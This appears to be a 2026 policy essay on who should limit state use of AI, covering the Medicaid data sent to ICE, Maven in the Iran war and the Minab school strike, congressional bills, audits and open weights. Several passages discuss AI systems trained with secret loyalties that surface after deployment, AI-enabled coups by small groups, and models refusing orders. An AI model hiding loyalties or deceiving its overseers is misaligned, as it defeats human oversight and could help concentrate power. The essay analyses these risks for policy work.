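Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has the addresses of tens of millions of people. A group of states sued to keep these records from ICE. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let ICE have basic details of people in the country unlawfully, but not the records of citizens and lawful immigrants.

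LAist (2026), citing court filings made public in July, reported that Medicaid officials improperly sent data on millions of people to ICE in January and that ICE passed it to Palantir. The government's lawyers said the file had been sent over a Microsoft Teams chat and was no longer there. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. At a hearing in April, Judge Chhabria had warned that if the government could not be careful enough, "then it can't use the information".

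The deletion request suggests that ICE recognised a mistake, but it does not establish that agents used the forbidden records to find anyone. The episode shows how a contractor can become a channel for abuse without deciding anything, since the customer sent Palantir data that the customer had no right to hold. The public learned of it because the states were in court and could demand documents.

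Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records of how it uses Palantir's tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. Palantir is not a defendant. In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter accusing the company of abandoning its founding principles by helping the Trump administration.

### Audit logs and elected governments

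Palantir's main technical defence is that its software shows users only the records they have permission to see and logs what they do with them. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC in February 2026 that people who oppose ICE should be protesting for more Palantir, because the product makes officials respect Fourth Amendment protections.

He has a point about individual misconduct. An officer who looks up a former girlfriend in a paper file or a shared spreadsheet may leave no trace, whereas a good audit log will show the search, the time and the name. An inspector general or a judge can also demand the logs. But usually the agency reads its own logs, so they do little against a practice that its leaders have ordered. Access controls apply only inside the system, so they could not stop ICE from sending a file over Teams.

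Palantir's political defence is that a software firm should not override the voters who choose the government, the legislatures that write immigration law or the courts that interpret it. In Interesting Times' *What Palantir Sees* (2025), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, presented the company's work for the state as patriotic. Many Americans voted for more deportations, and a contractor that sabotaged a lawful programme would be substituting its own politics for theirs.

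This argument assumes that the customer obeys the law, but the Medicaid transfer was unlawful. Palantir has not always treated an official request as sufficient. Karp said in 2017 that it would refuse to build a registry of Muslims. The internal page published in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* acknowledged risks to civil liberties that the company could not remove and had to accept if it took the work. In January 2026 Wired reported that Palantir had told employees ICE could build its own workflows on the platform, and that the company did not police each one. Palantir is therefore better placed than any model company to notice abuse at ICE, but it has chosen not to look for it systematically.

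### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven used radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications to show enemy positions in one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed routes and munitions. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that people using the system can confirm or correct the labels AI puts on objects.

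American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. In March the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) estimates that Maven contributed to almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

Sankar denies that AI picks the targets and describes targeting as a process. He says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Fifty people working ten eight-hour days put in 4,000 hours, or four hours a strike. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each. Others may have vetted the targets beforehand, so a strike may receive more human attention than this, but the planner has almost no time to notice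 that something is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other reports give slightly different figures.

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence was put up between the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had nevertheless labelled the school a target, and that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause.

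Later reporting agreed that the intelligence was old but disagreed about how much the technology mattered. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It added that a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing old and new satellite photographs. The Decoder relayed a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because military systems did not share it.

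In July three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the software worked as intended and officials overrode it.

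Bloomberg's account in September was the least favourable to the technology. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, but its headline goes further than the evidence, which does not establish that the strike was an AI failure.

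The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike, but it had not done so as of 26 November. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

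A mistaken strike is not necessarily an abuse of state power, but the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Ignoring warnings for the sake of speed could break those laws, and withholding the findings keeps Congress and the public from judging whether it did.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon is responsible whatever the software did. She compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, both before Claude existed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, agrees that unchallenged assumptions often cause such deaths, but told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military practice "can speed up that type of error".

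### What the suppliers knew and could refuse

Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. That is consistent with the accounts in which stale data was to blame, but Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check its claim while the review is secret.

Anthropic knew less, and in June Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, but he said that a human makes the final decision. Even press accounts of Claude's general work in Maven differ. Futurism relayed a description of it finding points of interest for intelligence officers, while The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude was not the only model involved in the war. In a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, the government told the court that it had used Grok for strikes on Iran, according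 to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* that Amodei also said the use of AI in the Minab strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines. He was probably right under the company's published terms, which ruled out weapons that fire without human involvement. No account suggests that the weapon used in the strike did so. Anthropic's policy would have permitted the strike even if it had been perfectly enforced, but Amodei had to trust that a human had made the decision.

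A company can act as a check only if it can see what its customer is doing and is willing to refuse. Anthropic was willing to refuse two uses but could not see either, and the Pentagon had treated its question about an earlier operation as a threat. Palantir could see far more but defended its customers' right to decide. A model company that sets no limits of its own and cannot see into a closed network meets neither condition, regardless of how its public policy is worded.

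Palantir could still add safeguards without claiming the right to veto a government's war. For instance, Maven could block a target from reaching planners until someone had compared recent satellite images with older ones, and record the name of anyone who overrode the rule. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven. Sankar told CBS in October that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users building AI applications choose among them. If one model refuses a task, the user can try another, and the company that trained the first model may never learn what the task was.

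## Who should set the limits: companies, governments or legislatures

Because the Pentagon's staff can now switch between models, one company's refusal rarely settles what the department does. There is still a serious case for company limits, starting with the fact that abuses of state power have usually needed many people to carry them out.

### From many hands to a few

Governments used to need a large staff to watch their citizens or crush their opponents, and some of that staff could refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that human reluctance limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, apply similar reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup plotters have needed the support of at least some soldiers and officials.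 In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

The more people an unlawful programme needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If it needs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If AI cuts the staff to five, the chance falls to about 5%.

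Real people do not act independently, and secrecy keeps most of them from knowing what they are part of. Staff at the telegraph companies helped with the NSA's SHAMROCK program for thirty years without stopping it. Mark Klein revealed Room 641A only after he had retired from AT&T. Human reluctance has been a real but unreliable check.

The next premise is that AI can do the work of soldiers and officials without their reluctance. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. People who run AI projects could give the systems secret loyalties that become apparent only after deployment. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers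 on the button", so a handful of people could command a drone army.

So far AI has replaced analysts and planners more than soldiers or arresting officers. ICE still sends officers to make arrests, and any of them can refuse. But analysts were often the people who could see a whole programme.

The last premise is that an AI supplier is one of the few outsiders whose cooperation the state still needs. Suppliers usually cannot see what happens on a classified network, as Anthropic's case showed. But they choose what to sell and how to train each version, so they have most of their influence before an abuse begins.

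If the premises hold, a supplier that refuses to help with a clear abuse replaces part of a protection that AI has removed, but it does not follow that companies should decide policy. Davidson and his colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, and governments to supervise the developers. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, and he wants the public to watch AI companies closely.

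### The democratic objection

One objection to companies setting the limits is that voters did not choose Amodei or Sam Altman and cannot remove them. Hegseth and Michael raised it for the Pentagon, and Thayer raised it for the America First Policy Institute. Palantir's executives use a similar argument to explain why they leave decisions to their customers. Wei and Shu, who take the strongest position among scholars, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are routed, which version runs, when the system refuses, what it logs, and who approves the final action. On their definition, an army that cannot override a model's refusals has given up part of its authority, even if an officer signs every order.

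The best reply distinguishes declining to sell from vetoing a decision. A company declines when it says in advance what its product is not for, which leaves the government free to buy from someone else, build its own system or ask Congress to compel the company. It vetoes a decision if it refuses after the government has committed itself and cannot go on without the company. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk did this at Kherson in 2022, when soldiers lost their connections during an attack. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the beginning, and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours of Anthropic refusing to drop those limits.

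The distinction blurs when the supplier is a chokepoint. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, and a delay that long can decide a war. Advance notice therefore matters as much as the right to refuse. A supplier that states its limits before signing, keeps the service running during a handover and never cuts off an operation in progress leaves the decision with the government.

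Thayer argues that a company should sell without conditions or not sell at all. But the buyer can also refuse the deal, and the Pentagon worked under Anthropic's conditions for about two years. His objection is stronger when a model reaches the military inside another contractor's product, because officers' work may then depend on conditions they never read.

The objection also depends on elected lawmakers having approved whatever a company refuses, and often they have not. The NSA's 2001 surveillance programme rested on a legal opinion that the agency's own lawyers were not allowed to read, and no independent court has ruled on the military's purchases of location data. A company that refuses openly in such a case may give Congress and the voters their first chance to decide.

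### Profit, power and pressure

A company may refuse for bad reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions two critics who see self-interest in such warnings: Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has since founded his own AI company, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. They suspect that frightening the public leads to rules that hurt smaller competitors. A limit can still be right when the company that sets it profits from it. The bigger problem is that profit affects which limits companies keep. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Google dropped bans on military work as the contracts grew. A company could also refuse a lawful programme because its staff dislike the party in office. Publishing the limits and applying them to every administration would make that easier to detect.

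AI companies could also abuse power. Amodei ranks them fourth among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control the models and could use their products to manipulate millions of people. Training would instil the secret loyalties that Davidson and his colleagues describe, just as it instils a refusal to spy on citizens. The Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour is therefore reasonable in general, though the evidence that Anthropic planned anything of the kind was weak.

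Amodei concedes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one partial answer. But Anthropic designed the trust, so it cannot reassure people who distrust the company.

The state can also press the company that is supposed to restrain it, as Judge Henderson warned in her dissent. Supporters of company limits have no good reply, because a company's willingness to resist depends on how much loss it can bear. Only a rule that also binds officials could relieve the pressure.

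### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress tried to write such rules. The main bills all cover Amodei's two subjects, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and apply only to the Defense Department.

| Bill and sponsor | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, Senator Slotkin, March | No AI monitoring of people in the United States without an individual legal basis | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision, unless the Secretary grants a waiver |
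| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Senator Gillibrand, June | Restricted | Fully autonomous weapons restricted; senior approval for some "high-consequence actions" |
| HALO Act, Senator Schiff, June | No AI surveillance of protest and other constitutional activity; limits on buying Americans' data | Named commanders, records of how targets are selected, a review process |
| Coons–Reed bill, June | Less specific than the others | Human supervision, means of shutting the weapon down, records, testing |

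The surveillance clause in the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) is stronger than any company's published contract. It would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so officials could not avoid the clause by buying the data. It would also protect everyone in the United States, including the foreign students and asylum seekers whom OpenAI's amendment appears to leave out.

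The text also has gaps. It would ban AI surveillance aimed "solely" at activities the First Amendment protects, so an agency could avoid the ban by adding a second purpose. It contains no penalty, no right for a victim to sue and no duty to report surveillance. The department would decide for itself whether it had an "individualized, articulable legal basis".

The weapons clause would let the Defense Secretary waive the requirement for human judgment for up to a year at a time, with notice to Congress within five days. The Secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon departs from the commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do. This test protects against malfunction, but a drone that perfectly carries out an illegal order would pass it, and Amodei and Davidson worry most about weapons that obey even illegal orders.

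UPI (2026) reported that the HALO Act would bar purchases of Americans' personal data that violate its terms. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, presents the act as the result of consultation with industry, defence experts and humanitarian organisations. Another bill, which MeriTalk compared with Gillibrand's and Slotkin's, would extend its limits to cover help the department gives other agencies. It would also protect staff who report misuse of AI and give them confidential and anonymous channels for doing so. These channels would fill a gap that no company can fill, because it is the people on a classified network who see how officials use the software.

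The sponsors' best chance was the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Schiff was considering that route. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority had accepted language close to a bill that the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, along with large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

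The committee's text would write the Pentagon's existing phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law and add detail about what it requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protection against domestic surveillance is weaker than in the other Democratic bills.

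In March, Senator Slotkin's office quoted her as saying that Congress was "behind" (*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). It still was in mid-October, when the full House had passed its defence bill but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong limits in the final bill.

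### What a statute would have changed

If Slotkin's surveillance clause had been law in 2025, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have been much smaller. The clause would have made mass surveillance of people in the United States unlawful, so Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording on that subject without giving up much. It would also have narrowed the OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements without anyone renegotiating them, whereas a company's own limit covers only its product and stops applying when the customer changes supplier.

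Autonomous weapons would have been harder to settle this way. Anthropic objected that Claude was not reliable enough, but the bills mostly ask for "appropriate" judgment, which the Pentagon already claimed to exercise. The committee's text also might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where a person reportedly approved a target based on old intelligence. If the text covered Maven, the records it requires could have shown investigators which data the planners had relied on, but Congress would still have had to obtain those records from the department.

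Leaving the decision to legislatures is not always safer. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies immunity, and in 2024 it widened the class of firms that must help with Section 702 surveillance. A majority that wanted mass surveillance could authorise it. Even so, members would have to vote in public, opponents could sue, and the next Congress could repeal the law, which are better conditions than a classified contract offers.

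### Warrants for purchased data

In his June essay, Amodei also asks Congress to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. The House passed a bill to do this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data while American agencies could not.

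A warrant rule would have made the greatest difference to Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from the Muslim prayer app. A warrant requires evidence about a particular person or place, and no judge could find such evidence against 98 million users. The rule would effectively ban bulk purchases, but agencies could still seek a warrant for one suspect's records.

It would not have covered the Medicaid file, because ICE got those records from another part of the government without buying them. It also would not cover information that officials gather themselves. Amodei's example is recording every conversation on public streets, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. AI could now transcribe the recordings and use them to infer people's loyalties. Slotkin's clause would cover both kinds of data if the Defense Department analysed them with AI,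 but it would not apply to ICE. A complete law would have to cover purchases, transfers between agencies and analysis of the data.

### Protection for suppliers that refuse openly

Congress could also change how officials may punish a refusal. The D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can count as a supply chain risk without any bad motive. A short amendment could establish that a restriction the supplier discloses in its contract is not sabotage or manipulation, which is roughly how Judge Henderson read the existing law.

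Under such a rule, the Pentagon could still have used ordinary contract terms to end Anthropic's contract in February 2026 and to bar other contractors from using Claude in its systems, but it could not have labelled the company a security danger for stating its limits. The amendment would also help the government. A supplier that expects to be punished for stating a condition openly has a reason to train the limit into the model without telling the customer, who may then discover it at the worst moment. Officials who fear hidden behaviour should therefore want suppliers to be able to object in writing.

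The protection should be narrow. It should not guarantee anyone a contract, or cover a company that hides a restriction or stops service without notice. It would do little against less visible penalties, such as losing the next bid, which Joseph Nacchio said had happened to Qwest.

### Independent audits

Anthropic and the Pentagon each asked the other for trust and did not get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using outside audits instead. Experts with secure access to a developer's confidential records, models and staff would check its claims about safety and security and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Governments already depend on outside auditors in this way for company accounts.

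Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more access and examine the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Auditors would also need independence from the companies that pay them, so the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a government-backed body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Defence contracts would carry especially strict audit requirements.

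An audit at the second level could have examined how Anthropic trained Claude Gov and whether the company had any means of disabling it. Answering the second question would have removed Michael's warning about a mid-operation shutdown before it entered an official assessment. The audit would also have reduced, but not eliminated, the fear of a subtly altered future version, because no current audit can rule out determined deception.

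An audit of the developer does not show what the customer does. An audit of Microsoft might have found that its Israeli subsidiary was hiding things from headquarters, but the auditors would not have seen Unit 8200's files. Somebody has to inspect the state's own records to find abuse by the state. Inspectors with security clearances could sample the logs of an AI system on a classified network and report to Congress, with a public summary of how many violations they found. Inspectors general do some of this work now, but they are part of the executive, and inspectors who answered to the legislature would be harder to silence. The NSA inspector general's account of warrantless wiretapping reached the public only through a leak.

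### Models that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose building limits into AI models but taking those limits from the law. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code rule by rule, as earlier scholars imagined, because language models can read and apply laws written in ordinary language.

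Limits written by the legislature restore some of the legal restraint that the state loses when it replaces people with software. Unlike software, American soldiers can be prosecuted for obeying a manifestly illegal order. Such limits also meet much of the democratic objection, because the company only carries them out. Amodei's June essay makes a related proposal for autonomous weapons, which he thinks should respond to court orders and legislation. A judge or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or the weapons might be trained to seek out legitimate authority.

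Such a system's effect would have depended on whether it had the relevant facts. It could have done the most in the Medicaid case, where an agent that managed the transfer and had read Judge Chhabria's order could have stopped the file from being sent.

The warrantless wiretapping programme would have been a harder test. A law-following system at a telephone company could have detected that the early letters lacked the certificate that wiretap law required. The government would probably have supplied one in October 2001, but it might not have been able to in March 2004, because the Attorney General had not signed the President's renewal of the programme.

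The system would not have helped at Minab, where nothing in the data reportedly marked the building as a school. It would also struggle with ELITE, because a request for addresses looks the same whether or not the agents will follow the rules on arrests.

Disputed law is the greatest problem for the proposal. If the model must treat the executive's legal opinions as binding, the executive could get it to do almost anything. If the model follows its own reading of the Constitution instead, a mistake could block a lawful operation, and the company would again decide, through training, what the state may do. A workable rule would probably have the model refuse plain violations, such as defying a court order, and refer unclear cases to a named human lawyer. Whoever trains the model can also remove the refusals, so the proposal needs a statute that requires them and an auditor who tests for them.

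### Interchangeable suppliers

Wei and Shu's design for swappable models would convert each model's output to a common format and keep a reduced mode for when a model is unavailable. No model could trigger a strike directly, and staff could reject a model's advice without breaking the workflow.

With such a system in place, the Pentagon might have replaced Claude in days instead of months, and it would have had less reason to threaten Anthropic or to listen to it. As the four-supplier example showed, each added supplier makes it less likely that all of them will refuse.

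Davidson and his colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but for a different reason. If one company supplied everything, a single hidden loyalty in its AI could spread through the whole army. Using several providers is a good defence against a disloyal company but does little to stop the state from abusing the AI it buys. Wei and Shu's logs and human approvals could restrain the state, but the state owns both in their design, so they would check its power only if someone outside the military could see them.

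### Models that no supplier can withdraw

A government can already remove the supplier's veto by running an open-weight model that nobody else controls. Maven now offers some of these models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a small cluster to run. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has released them, recalling every copy is practically impossible.

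The supplier then loses all its means of influence, including trained refusals, which the government's engineers can remove. Grogan adds that the state would no longer depend on the supplier's finances or on whether its staff can get security clearances. The supplier could still fall behind on new releases, and the state would have to wait or find another source.

The same independence also protects weak customers from powerful states. If the International Criminal Court ran an open model on its own computers, Washington could not order an American company to switch it off. A ban on open weights would therefore give some suppliers more power to resist the Pentagon, but it would also give the American government more power over everyone who depends on those suppliers.

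A government could instead train its own model. Congress would then control the budget and could attach conditions or question the laboratory's director, giving it more direct control than it has over a commercial developer. But the engineers would be public employees or cleared contractors, bound by secrecy law and answerable to the officials whose orders they might want to refuse. Grogan expects classified AI to diverge permanently from commercial AI, with capabilities that outsiders cannot see or measure. No company could refuse to update such a system, and customers and shareholders would not know about it.

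A government that ran its own model would choose what the model refused to do. If a law required the model to refuse plainly illegal orders, inspectors from outside the executive would have to test each version before agencies used it, and again after any retraining.
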